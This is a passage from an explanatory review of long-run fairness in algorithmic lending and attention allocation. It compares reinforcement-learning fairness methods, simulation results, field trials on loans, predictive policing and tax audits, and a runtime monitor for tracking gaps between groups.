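Here Δₜ is the fairness gap before the decision, such as the difference between two groups' true positive rates, and Δₜ₊₁ is the gap after it. The designer chooses the weights β and the largest tolerable gap, ω. The β₁ term is negative whenever the gap exceeds ω. The β₂ term applies only when the gap exceeds ω, and is negative when the decision widens the gap.

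Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the gap is 12 and the three weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A decision that widens the gap to 14 points loses 0.045 (0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.02) from its advantage. A decision that narrows it to 11 points loses 0.035.

A weakness of the β₁ term, at least in this form, is that it depends only on the gap before the decision, so it lowers the advantage of approving and of refusing by the same amount. In the basic version of this kind of learning, such a term cancels out on average and does not push the program toward either decision. The β₂ term therefore probably has most of the influence on what the program learns to do.

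### How the learned rules did

Yu and colleagues compared POCAR with a learner that had no fairness term, a learner with the penalty in its reward, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an established method for maximising reward under constraints. They ran all four in the 2020 lending and attention environments, alongside the rules from the 2020 study.

In the attention environment with five sites, every learned rule earned more reward than the greedy rule. POCAR and the learner with a penalised reward did about equally well, and both beat the learner with no fairness term. Yu and colleagues explain that the score in this comparison included a fairness term, so it is no surprise that the learner without one did worse. With ten sites, where the greedy rule collapsed, POCAR was fairer and earned more reward than the learner with a penalised reward. CPO was about as fair as POCAR but took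 two to three times as long to train.

In lending, POCAR earned more than the equal-opportunity bank, but the equal-opportunity bank had the smallest gap in true positive rates. CPO kept the gap small but made no profit. The other banks with a fairness term earned more than the banks that pursued only profit, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to the banks with a fairness term making more loans.

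A constraint can't raise the highest profit a bank could make, so the profit-only banks in this experiment must have fallen short of that maximum. The one from the 2020 study maximizes only the current round's profit, and the learned one had apparently not found the best rule by the end of its training. The experiment shows that a fairness term can help an imperfect search, but it isn't evidence that fairness is profitable.

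Yu and colleagues stress that their banks, unlike the equal-opportunity bank, saw only each applicant's score and group. But the training penalty used the true positive rates of all applicants, and in the tests of SELLF, POCAR barely reduced the gap without that information.

With this method, the designer also still has to choose how much weight to give fairness. For the attention problem, Yu and colleagues gave the ordinary advantage a weight of 0.05 and the two penalties a combined weight of 0.95.

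### A ratio of long-run totals

Xu and colleagues argue that POCAR's time horizon is too short, because it checks only whether the next decision widens the gap. Their method, ELBERT, estimates how a decision affects fairness in all later rounds.

It starts from two totals for each group. Supply, S, is the amount of some benefit the group receives over the whole run, and demand, D, is the amount it could have received. For equality of opportunity, S counts the approved applicants who would repay and D counts everyone who would repay. The group's long-term benefit rate is S/D, and the bias of a rule is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Both totals can give later rounds less weight.

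Xu and colleagues add up results across rounds before dividing because groups can have equal rates in every round but unequal rates overall, as in the 2020 lending experiment. A program that minimised the gap in each round would leave this overall difference uncorrected. It would also give people unequal weight. If 100 members of a group apply in one round and only one applies in the next, a refusal in the first round counts for a hundredth as much as a refusal in the second.

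ELBERT maximises the reward minus α times the squared bias, where α is a weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles sums over time but not ratios of sums, so Xu and colleagues use the rule for differentiating a quotient. If a decision is expected to change a group's supply by A_S and its demand by A_D, it changes the group's rate by about

A_S/D − S × A_D/D²

The program can learn A_S and A_D in the same way as it learns the advantage for profit.

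Suppose 80 members of a group would repay a loan and the bank approves 40 of them, so the approval rate among those who would repay is 50%. Approving one more raises the rate to 51.25%. But the rate also rises, to 40/79 or 50.6%, if one of the 40 who were refused would no longer repay. A program that maximises this rate therefore scores slightly higher when people it would have refused become worse risks.

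This worry applies to the lending results. ELBERT reduced bias in the lending environment to 0.02, compared with about 0.16 for a learner with no fairness term and more than 0.08 for POCAR, and its profits were high. Xu and colleagues report that it did so both by approving more good applicants in the disadvantaged group and by reducing the number of good applicants in that group, a drop they describe as mild.

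In the harder attention-allocation environment, ELBERT had the lowest bias and the highest reward of the methods tested. Much of the improvement in bias came from fewer incidents at the site with the lowest discovery rate and more incidents at the site with the highest, a change that people near the second site might not welcome.

Xu and colleagues suggest an extra term to limit the number of incidents. A designer can also reverse the term to reward a larger D where demand is good, as with qualified applicants. Xu and colleagues didn't find the term necessary in their experiments, but a designer who uses this measure should at least report S and D separately.

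### Aiming for a fair equilibrium

Another approach is to choose the state the population should end up in, then look for a fixed rule that leads there. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, describe each group by the share of its members at each credit score. The decision rule, the repayment probabilities and the effects of loans determine the chance of moving from any score to any other. If these chances stay constant, the scores form a Markov chain.

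In an invented example with only two scores, the bank always lends to people with the high score, and 10% of them default and drop to the low score. It lends to people with the low score with probability p. Half of those borrowers repay and rise to the high score, while everyone else stays put. The share at the high score, h, stops changing when as many people fall as rise:

0.1h = 0.5p(1 − h)

If p is 20%, h settles at 50%, and if p is 60%, it settles at 75%, no matter how many people had the high score at the start.

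That last property holds for any Markov chain in which people can eventually get from every score to every other and do not move in a fixed cycle. If p is zero, the chain does not meet this condition, because nobody can leave the low score. Rateike and colleagues include the condition as a constraint in their search, which looks for the rule with the highest long-run profit among those that meet it and have nearly equal true positive rates once the scores have settled.

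By the same mathematics, a subsidy that raises h from 50% to 80% in one round helps only temporarily if the bank keeps p at 20%, because h falls back to about 53% within ten rounds. Changing the price of credit, the advice given to refused applicants, or p itself has a lasting effect because it changes the level at which h settles. In one simulation, Rateike and colleagues added a programme that advised refused applicants on how to qualify, and the approval rate among people likely to repay rose from about 81% to 94%.

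They tested the approach on US FICO data, with scores divided into four bands, and compared the long-run rule with short-term rules refitted in every round. The long-run rule reached the fairness target and made only slightly less profit than a rule that maximised profit without regard to fairness. The short-term rule with a fairness penalty also became fair, but it did so by lending to everybody.

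A fixed rule has practical advantages. Updating a rule by trial is slow because a lender can wait up to 30 years to see how a loan turns out. After each update, two people with the same features may also get different decisions because they applied at different times, which can damage trust.

The drawback is that the target only constrains the long-run state. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that treatment may be unfair while the population is still changing, and suggest subsidies to protect people during that time. The subsidies would need funding, but they work in the model because a one-off subsidy doesn't change the long-run state.

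### Splitting a gap into its causes

If one group gains more than another, a designer needs to know how much of the difference the rule caused. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) measures how much each group's qualifications, such as credit scores, improve over a run. A rule has qualification gain parity if the average gain is the same for both groups.

They split any difference in gains into three parts using two imaginary cases. In the first, the bank refuses everybody. In the second, people's scores change as they would under the bank's rule, but each round counts only the gain they could expect after a refusal. The numbers here are invented.

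| Case | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's rule | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Scores move as under the rule, gains counted as if refused | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| The bank refuses everybody | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Five points of the difference would have arisen without any lending, perhaps because group 1's incomes were growing faster. Lear and Zhang call this the spurious effect. Another two points are the indirect effect of past loans, which have moved people to scores from which they gain either more or less. The remaining 13 are the direct effect of the loans. A bank that wanted to close the gap through its lending would start with those 13 points.

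The direct effect is related to a criterion called benefit fairness, under which people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. This doesn't guarantee that the groups gain equally on average. If a loan would raise the scores of 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 by 20 points, and the bank lends to all of them and nobody else, group 1 gains 12 points on average and group 2 gains four.

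Lear and Zhang added a penalty for unequal gains to a reinforcement learner and tested it in a modified version of the 2020 lending environment, in which scores also drift for reasons unrelated to loans. The learner left a smaller difference in gains than POCAR and two other methods did, and its profits were fairly competitive. During training, the direct effect changed much more than the indirect one. A second version, which also penalised departures from benefit fairness, tended to earn less.

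Equal gains preserve the initial gap. If group 1 begins 50 points ahead and both groups gain 30, group 1 is still 50 points ahead. Lear and Zhang therefore offer another version that counts the initial difference as part of the gap to close.

### When a group applies less

The experiments with these methods assume that the rule doesn't affect who applies. *Simulating Eutopia* makes applications depend on past lending. Its simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The researchers used US income data to derive their starting wealth, which ranges from $10,000 to $200,000. The men are about $13,000 richer on average.

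Each person asks to borrow the same amount every time, typically around $30,000, and has a fixed default risk between 5% and 25%. The researchers assign these risks by wealth rank within each sex, so men and women are equally risky on average. The bank earns 18% of the loan if the borrower repays and loses all of it otherwise, so it breaks even at a default risk of about 15%. A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan. A person's wealth doesn't change if they default or the bank refuses the loan.

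Two things determine how often a group applies:

- **Relative wealth:** If r is the group's average wealth divided by the population's, its basic application rate is proportional to 1 + 2(r − 1), down to a minimum. If men are 10% richer than average and women 10% poorer, men apply 1.5 times as often.
- **Recent approvals:** Each approval briefly raises the application rate of the borrower's group. A refusal has no direct effect, but a group that gets few loans misses this boost and also falls behind in wealth.

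A small lead can therefore grow without unequal treatment. When the bank approved every application, men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's.

The researchers compared seven fixed rules with three learning methods. Policy gradient and soft actor-critic are standard methods that treat the population's response as given. Performative policy gradient also accounts for how a change in the rule would alter later applications. Each learner maximised profit plus a fairness term based on either true positive rates or average wealth. The term could penalise the gap between the two groups' figures, reward the lower figure or reward their sum. The term's weight normally rose while the rule missed a fairness target and fell once the rule met it.

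The table gives average results for the performative learner over ten runs. Each run had 3,000 episodes of 200 rounds after training.

| Fairness term | Profit, as a share of the profit-only rule's | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's | Men and women who never got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1,181,000 | 4.7 | – |
| Gap in true positive rates | 99% | $1,087,000 | 4.0 | 24% and 21% |
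| Lower true positive rate | 90% | $208,000 | 1.2 | 26% and 15% |
| Sum of true positive rates | 90% | $535,000 | 1.8 | 25% and 17% |
| Gap in wealth, adjusting weight | 17% | $72,000 | 1.06 | 0% and 0% |
| Gap in wealth, fixed weight | 65% | $47,000 | 1.05 | 1% and 1% |
| Poorer group's wealth | 17% | $3,082,000 | 0.10 | 0% and 0% |
| Sum of both groups' wealth | 63% | $1,956,000 | 0.14 | 6% and 0% |

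The dollar figures are large because each person in the simulation takes out dozens or hundreds of loans. These figures are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting anyone's wealth.

The rule that penalised the gap in true positive rates met its target almost at once. The weight on fairness then dropped to nearly zero, and the rule behaved much like the profit-only one. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men eventually filed four times as many applications as women and so received four times as many loans. The share of women who received a loan in an episode peaked early and then fell to about 2%.

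The rule with a fixed penalty on the wealth gap approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's. Both groups kept applying at similar rates and received similar numbers of loans. An auditor who compared approval rates would therefore find almost no difference in how these two rules treat men and women, even though the rules had very different results.

The rules based on true positive rates left between 15% and 26% of each group without any loan during the whole run. This is partly because each applicant's risk is fixed, whatever they do, so a bank that avoids the riskiest applicants turns away the same people every time.

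### What the Eutopia results support

*Simulating Eutopia* concludes that long-run equity requires a learner that anticipates people's responses and a fairness term based on outcomes. The case for the fairness term is stronger, because a wealth gap keeps reopening and a penalty on it stays effective. But a term based on outcomes can still fail. When the rule rewarded the poorer group's wealth, women overtook men and then grew richer ten times as fast, and the rule never corrected this. Only the penalty on a gap in either direction kept the groups' wealth close.

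The two-thirds profit figure depends on a weight that the researchers set by hand at 1.87. When the weight adjusted itself instead, the same rule closed most of the gap but made only 17% of the maximum profit. A lender wanting the better result would have to search for a suitable weight, and might need a different one for a different population.

The evidence that the learner must anticipate responses is weak. Soft actor-critic doesn't anticipate them, but with a penalty on the wealth gap it earned 70% of the maximum profit and left a gap of only $8,000, better than the performative learner on both measures. The researchers set this method aside because it settled on much the same score cutoff under most of the fairness terms and its loans went mostly to people who were already wealthier. Those criticisms are fair, but a cutoff worked well for this fairness term.

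The averages also hide how much individual runs differ. In the version with the adjusting weight, men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, so the gaps partly cancel out in the $72,000 figure. The average gap within a run was $252,000. When the researchers doubled the strength of the population's response, that average rose to about $1.2 million. The gap stayed low in some of those runs and grew out of control in others.

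This simulation also can't reproduce the 2020 study's conflict between more loans and lower scores, because borrowing never makes anybody poorer in it. The riskiest borrowers default a quarter of the time. If each default cost them more than about half the loan, lending to them would reduce their expected wealth, and a rule that lent to everyone would look less generous.

### How far to trust an optimised rule

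The best argument for searching for a lending rule in a simulator is that searching with real borrowers would be worse. Xu and colleagues needed two million steps, with one applicant at each step, to train their rules by trial and error. *Simulating Eutopia* argues that measuring long-run harm with real borrowers would mean deploying rules expected to fail, which is hard to defend ethically or reconcile with fair-lending law.

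But a search finds the best rule only for the measure and the simulator it is given. Xu and colleagues' method did best on long-run ratios, and Lear and Zhang's did best on differences in gains. POCAR did well in its designers' own tests but trailed in both of those studies. These comparisons show that each method does well on the measure it targets, but they don't show which measure a lender should choose.

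A badly chosen measure is more dangerous in a search than in an ordinary evaluation, because the program searches for rules that score well on it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to satisfy their constraint may not be socially acceptable. Rateike and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in choosing the target. This is sensible, but people can't foresee every way of meeting a target, so those communities should also see the simulated results before anyone adopts the rule. A written objective at least gives them something to dispute, whereas a rule that ignores the long run still has consequences that nobody has to state or defend.

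The simulator may also be wrong about how people respond. The performative learner in Eutopia calculates these responses from the simulator's own equations, which no real lender has. Rateike and colleagues tested what happens when a decision-maker has to estimate the responses instead. They generated artificial histories from data on reoffending and compared four ways of finding a rule.

| Source of information | Final gap in true positive rates | Gap added up over 200 rounds |
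|---|---|---|
| True responses known | 0.9 points | 3.3 |
| Old records only | 7.0 points | 13.0 |
| New decisions only, starting from a guess | 8.0 points | 15.4 |
| Old records, then ten rounds of updates | 1.0 point | 5.1 |

Using old records alone missed the one-point target by a wide margin, even though the process that generated them matched the model perfectly. Combining them with new data nearly solved the problem. But the data record whether people reoffend within two years, so ten rounds of updates would take about twenty years. A lender that makes three-month loans could learn much faster than a mortgage lender.

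Applicants may also find a learned rule hard to understand. In Eutopia, the bank's decision comes from a neural network whose inputs include the average wealth and default rate of each group. A woman could be refused because women as a group had recently overtaken men, which has nothing to do with her own finances. The bank also decides at random, using a probability from the network, so an identical application might succeed the next day. The network's inputs include sex, which a US bank could not lawfully use to decide on ordinary loans.

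A simpler rule avoids some of these problems. With four score bands and two groups, Rateike and colleagues' rule consists of eight approval probabilities, which a lender could print on a single page. The designer can also require that a higher score never reduces the chance of approval. The rule still uses chance and group membership, but people can at least see what it is.

A lender should therefore probably search among simple thresholds before it trains a neural network. Twenty possible thresholds for each of two groups make 400 combinations, and a computer can try them all. If a network then does much better in the simulator, the designer should find out what the network does differently. There may be a good reason to lend to some people below the threshold, or the network may be exploiting a mistake in the simulator.

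## Checking the model against the world and monitoring it

A rule that does well in a simulator will do well in use only if real borrowers and sites respond roughly as the simulated ones do. The developers of ML-fairness-gym answer "yes and no" to the question of whether simulated results apply to the real world. They suggest using a simulation to find a pattern, such as lending that widens a credit gap, and then looking for that pattern in real data. They also warn users not to take the story attached to each environment too seriously, since the lending environment leaves out most of real lending. They say simulation can also be used to test how well an outside auditor could judge a rule from the observable data alone.

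A simple comparison of ordinary records mixes the effect of a decision with the reasons for it, because people who get loans differ from people who don't, and districts with many patrols differ from districts with few. Random assignment avoids this problem. An experiment could check three assumptions in the lending simulations: a repaid loan raises the borrower's score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

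### Borderline loans in South Africa

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that made small, expensive loans. In late 2004, its loan officers approved 1,405 new applicants, rejected 705 as clearly unsuitable, and marked 787 as borderline rejections. A computer program then randomly selected 325 of the borderline applicants for the officers to approve. The officers had a financial reason to avoid bad loans, and only 53% of the selected applicants received a loan. The standard loan ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median amount was $127, or 40% of a borrower's monthly income.

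Because the officers chose whom to lend to, the researchers compared everyone the computer picked with everyone it didn't. About half of those picked got a loan, so the effect of a loan itself is roughly twice the difference between the two groups.

Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have work. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line. The picked applicants also showed signs of more stress. All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans probably helped people keep their jobs, perhaps by paying for transport. The size of this effect is uncertain, though, because the picked applicants were only 2.8 points less likely to say they had left a job.

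These results contradict the assumption that refusal does no harm. They fit better with Williams and Kolter's model, in which refused applicants fall behind, although the experiment doesn't show how far behind they fall.

The evidence on credit scores is weaker. The picked applicants were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a score after about one year and 6.7 points more likely after about two. The researchers found no change in scores among people who had one, but that comparison isn't fully random because the loans affected who had a score.

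The experiment's result is consistent with the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, a gain of 75 points for a repayment and a loss of 150 for a default, but does not confirm them. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the borderline loans in full, so the assumed changes imply an average gain of about 11 points per loan, or five or six points when averaged over everyone the computer picked. The experiment could rule out a fall of much more than 11 points, but probably could not distinguish a rise of five from no change.

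The experiment casts more doubt on the assumption that a profit-seeking bank stops lending before its loans begin to lower scores. A borrower who took 1,000 rand had to repay 1,470. If defaulters paid nothing, the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 68%. That is barely above two-thirds, the probability at which a borrower's expected score stays the same under Liu and colleagues' figures. If each defaulter paid one of the four instalments, the lender would break even at 57%. These calculations leave out staff costs, but Karlan and Zinman estimate that the borderline loans still made about $32 each. A lender charging this much could profit from loans that lower scores on average.

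The borderline loans went to people whom loan officers were willing to reconsider, so the results may not hold for the weakest applicants. The study also didn't test whether lending changed the gap between social groups. But lenders can repeat the design elsewhere. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a lender in Manila that randomly accepted some marginal applications for business loans.

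### Credit-builder loans in St Louis

A credit-builder loan gives people a repayment record without giving them money to spend. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) studied a version in which a credit union in St Louis put $600 in a locked account. The customer paid about $54 a month for a year, and the credit union released $50 after each payment. Credit bureaus recorded this as an ordinary instalment loan, including any late payments. The product therefore comes close to isolating the effect of a repayment record on a credit score.

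The trial included 1,531 members who were interested in the loan. The researchers randomly offered it to some immediately and told the rest to take about 50 minutes of online financial education first. Staff didn't enforce this requirement, and only six people started the course, but the requirement still discouraged many from taking out the loan. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had taken it out, compared with 12% of the second.

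On average, the easier offer changed credit scores by −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The effect of taking a loan is much less certain, because the offer led only 18 people in every 100 to take a loan they would otherwise not have taken. The effect on each of those people would be about 5.5 times as large, or −10 points, with a standard error of about 15. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 40 points to a gain of nearly 20.

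About 40% of those who took the loan paid at least one instalment more than 30 days late. If a late payment counted as a default, Liu and colleagues' figures would predict an average loss of 15 points, which is well within that range, as is an effect of zero.

The effect also varied widely around the average. Burke and colleagues used a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people who respond differently. After six months, the offer had raised scores by an estimated 15 points for the third of the sample with the least existing instalment borrowing and lowered them by an estimated 17 points for the third with the most. The estimates were similar after a year, but by 18 months there was no longer evidence that the effect differed between people.

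The exact sizes are hard to believe, since they imply a change of more than 80 points for each additional loan. The difference in direction is more credible because the payment records help explain it. Among the people with the most existing debt, the offer led to more late payments, probably mostly on their other loans. Even a $54 monthly payment, most of which was returned right away, seems to have been too much for some of them.

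Any model in which a score changes only according to whether the borrower repays the loan in question misses that loan's effect on the borrower's other debts. A customer could pay this bank on time, fall behind with another lender as a result, and end up with a lower score, even though the bank's own accounts would show a success. A better simulation would include each person's other debts in its state, and a real lender would need to check credit-bureau records as well as its own.

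In the same trial, among people who got the immediate offer, those who took the loan improved by 11 points relative to those who didn't. These borrowers were probably improving anyway, because the offer had no detectable effect on the average score. Without the random assignment, a lender might have mistaken the 11-point difference for the benefit of the loan.

| Assumption | Borderline loans in South Africa | Credit-builder loans in St Louis |
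|---|---|---|
| Repayment raises a score | More people had a score; no detectable change in the score itself | Probably true for people with little other debt |
| Default lowers a score | Not tested separately | Probably true, but the missed payments may be on other loans |
| Refusal changes nothing | Contradicted for work, hunger and income | Not tested, since the credit union refused nobody |

Neither trial could assign repayment or default at random, because borrowers decide whether to repay or discover that they can't. A lender can randomise only loan offers, so it will have to estimate the separate effects of repayment and default with weaker methods. But it can directly measure the overall effect of lending, which is more useful for choosing a threshold.

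### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

For attention allocation, we need to know whether extra patrols change what the police record and whether they reduce crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly selected to be one made by an algorithm or one made by a human crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had.

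Black, Latino and white people each made up about the same share of arrests on both kinds of day. Total arrests in each division didn't rise significantly on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

| Division | Arrests in the boxes, analyst and algorithm | Reported crimes in the boxes, analyst and algorithm | Arrests per crime, analyst and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
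| Foothill | 33 and 61 | 221 and 714 | 14.9% and 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 and 57 | 485 and 1,021 | 7.0% and 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 and 208 | 993 and 1,937 | 10.3% and 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues conclude that there were more arrests because the algorithm picked places with more crime. This is reasonable, since most of the crimes the algorithm predicted, such as burglary and car theft, are ones that victims report. But if officers recorded more offences simply because they were there, recorded crimes and arrests would rise together, and the effect would not show up in the ratio of arrests to crimes.

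The small number of arrests also limits what the trial can show about race. In the Southwest boxes, black people accounted for 70% of arrests on the analyst's days (71 of 102) and 76% on the algorithm's days (158 of 208). The standard error of that difference is about five percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no change and a rise of 15 points.

The trial provides even less evidence about a runaway loop like the one in the urn model, for two reasons. The algorithm learned from crime reports, so the extra arrests didn't feed back into it. The two methods also alternated by day within the same division, so anything patrols added to the crime records one day was available to both the algorithm and the analyst the next. A loop could have grown for months without producing a difference between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. To detect one, a police force would have to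 assign each district to one method for a long period and keep the districts' records separate.

The doubling of arrests is still a warning for any system that learns from arrests. If this algorithm had learned from them, the boxes it chose would have given it about twice as much new data as the boxes an analyst chose. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

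The attention simulations also assume that incidents decrease where the agency sends people. In a Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrol with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analyst's. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the trial couldn't establish that one was larger than the other. These figures also don't show whether the effect builds up from one day to the next, as it does under the simulated rule.

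Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded the software company PredPol, as Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published paper. A trial without that conflict of interest gave a less favourable result. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, the research organisation RAND tested a different predictive system in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime. An agency's sensitivity analysis should therefore include cases where attention has a very small effect or none.

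### What random tax audits revealed

Tax authorities audit some people at random, so they have data on people they had no particular reason to check. Police forces usually lack such data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), along with records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then checked the method against a smaller set of returns from people who had reported their race.

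The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. A difference in audit rates alone doesn't show that the selection was unfair, since one group might owe more unpaid tax. To check this, the agency needs to know how likely it is to audit people who owe the same amount. For people in one group who underpaid by a given amount, that chance is

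(group's audit rate × share of its audited members who underpaid by that amount) / (share of the whole group who did)

Suppose the agency audits 3% of a group, and 20% of those it audits underpaid by more than $5,000. If 10% of the whole group underpaid by that much, each of them has, on average, a 6% chance of being audited (3% × 0.2 / 0.1). The agency can get the first two numbers from ordinary audits, but it can get the 10% figure only from random audits. Using this method, Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants at every level of underpayment.

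They then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which people who claim the credit to audit. The table compares the results for the same total number of audits.

| How the IRS selects returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underpayment, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
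| Largest excess claim for credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted excess claim for credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The disparity reverses when the aim changes from wrongly claimed credits to total unpaid tax. The people with the largest excess claims had often claimed a child who didn't qualify, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The people with the most unpaid tax had usually hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. If the IRS could pick out the largest underpayments in advance, it would find an average of about $22,600 per audit, compared with $9,600 if it picked out the largest excess claims.

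This disparity probably came mainly from the IRS's choice of what to look for, rather than from a feedback loop in which past audits of Black taxpayers led to more of them. The researchers trained the simulated algorithm in the last row of the table only on random audits, which past targeting can't distort, and it still came close to reproducing the actual audit rates. More random audits would have helped the IRS notice the problem, but wouldn't have fixed it unless the agency also changed its objective.

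The study doesn't track how audits in one year affect those in the next, so it can't rule out that feedback adds to the disparity. It also relies on estimates of race, and even a thorough audit can miss hidden income. Changing the objective would raise the cost of audits, because auditing business income is more expensive than sending letters asking for proof that a child qualifies.

The study shows that other agencies could use random checks to reveal kinds of violation that targeted inspections aren't designed to find, as well as to correct their estimates of incident rates. A food inspector who only checks refrigerators will have excellent records on refrigerators, but would need to fully inspect some randomly chosen kitchens to learn that the bigger danger was somewhere else.

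### Monitoring the gap after launch

Field experiments are slow, and their results can go out of date. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose a runtime monitor, a small program that tracks a system's decisions as they happen and updates an estimate of the gap between groups. They compare it with control engineering, where a controller that measures its results and adjusts works better with a faulty model than one that follows a fixed plan.

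In lending, the monitor receives four facts about each applicant: group, credit score, the bank's decision, and whether the person repaid. It doesn't require the bank's rule or anyone's repayment probability, so a regulator could run it without access to the bank's software.

It does need a change function, which gives the effect of each event on the group's average score. If the group has N members and a loan moves a score by one point, the function is

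- +1/N when a borrower below the top score repays;
- −1/N when a borrower above the bottom score defaults;
- 0 in all other cases.

In a group of 100, a default that lowers one borrower's score by one point lowers the group's average by 0.01. If the monitor's estimated averages were 5.00 for group 1 and 4.00 for group 2, such a default in group 2 would widen the estimated gap from 1.00 to 1.01.

The change function tracks how far the average has moved but not where it started. The monitor has to estimate that from applicants' scores, and it can't simply average them, because the early scores come from a population that has since changed. If a group's average fell steadily from 5 to 4, the plain average of all its applicants' scores would be about 4.5. The monitor instead uses

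(1/t) × Σ(xₛ − Dₛ) + Dₜ

where t is the number of applicants seen from the group, xₛ is the score of applicant s, and Dₛ is the total change in the group's average before that person applied. Subtracting Dₛ converts every score to its equivalent in the starting population. In the example, the converted scores average about 5. The total change is −1, so the estimate is 4, which is correct.

### How precise the estimate is

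Henzinger and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If scores run from 0 to c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate for one group is off by no more than

c × √(2 ln(2/δ) / t)

The monitor calculates the error in the gap by using half of δ for each group and adding the two errors. The table shows the results for scores from 0 to 6 at 95% confidence.

| Applicants seen in each group | Maximum error in each average | Maximum error in the gap |
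|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With 100 applicants from each group, the monitor provides almost no information. A small lender might need years of data to detect a gap of half a point. The limits are cautious, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded quantities, would justify limits half as large.

The 95% also applies to each moment separately. Someone who watches the monitor continuously and acts the first time it shows a problem has a more than 5% chance of a false alarm. A lender that plans 60 monthly checks could divide δ by 60, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in five years below 5% but makes the limits about 39% wider.

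### The tests of the monitor and their limits

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated lending from ML-fairness-gym, using a profit-maximising bank, an equal-opportunity bank and three starting gaps. Its estimates matched the true gap throughout and showed that the profit-maximising bank ended with the smaller gap, as in the 2020 study. Each update took about three millionths of a second.

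For attention, the monitor estimates the gap between two sites in the chance that inspectors discover an incident. The change function is the attention environment's own rule for how incident rates respond to inspectors. The monitor estimates each site's rate and converts it into a discovery probability. In this version, every site has at least one incident per round, plus a random number with average λ. With a single inspector, the discovery probability is

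(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

If the monitor is given only a range for λ, from 1.5 to 2.5, the probability is between 37% and 52%. The researchers tried three allocation rules with five and ten sites, and the monitor again tracked the true gap. An update took about 28 millionths of a second.

The monitor is therefore fast enough, but getting it the information it needs might be a problem. In the attention test, it received the total number of incidents at each site, including those that inspectors missed. A real agency doesn't have that number. Until someone extends the method to incomplete counts, an agency would have to give the monitor results from random checks.

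The lending version assumes that each applicant is a random draw from the group. If people with low scores stop applying, the monitor will overestimate the group's average. The monitor also receives each loan's repayment result immediately, whereas a real bank may wait years for it.

The biggest weakness is probably the change function, because it contains the same assumptions that the field experiments call into question. Suppose a default actually lowers a score by two points but the function assumes one, so a group's average falls steadily by two points while the monitor calculates a drop of only one. After 10,000 applicants, the estimate is half a point too high, although the stated error is at most 0.18. More data would reduce the stated error without correcting the estimate. A lender can catch this by comparing the estimate with the plain average score of its latest 1,000 applicants.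 If the two keep differing, either the change function is wrong or the applicants no longer represent the group.

A monitor also can't show why a gap is growing. Unemployment might have risen more in one group, or another lender might have changed its rules. To separate these causes from the effect of its new rule, a lender could keep a few randomly chosen branches on the old rule and run a monitor on each set of branches.

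### Warning signs

A lender or agency can watch for most of the problems seen in the simulations and field studies by tracking a few figures for each group or site.

| Warning sign | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Loans harm borrowers in ways the bank's accounts don't show | Late payments to other lenders in the year after a loan, compared with applicants whom the bank refused at random |
| A group is giving up on the bank | Number of new and returning applicants each quarter |
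| True positive rates improve because fewer people can repay | Estimated number of applicants who would repay, next to the rate itself |
| Records reflect where inspectors go | Incidents per visit in random checks, compared with each site's share of recorded incidents |
| Inspectors look for the wrong thing | Most serious violations in random full inspections that targeted ones would have missed |
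| Discovery rates become equal while harm grows | Estimated total number of incidents at each site |
| The monitor's assumptions no longer hold | Difference between its estimate and the average score of recent applicants |
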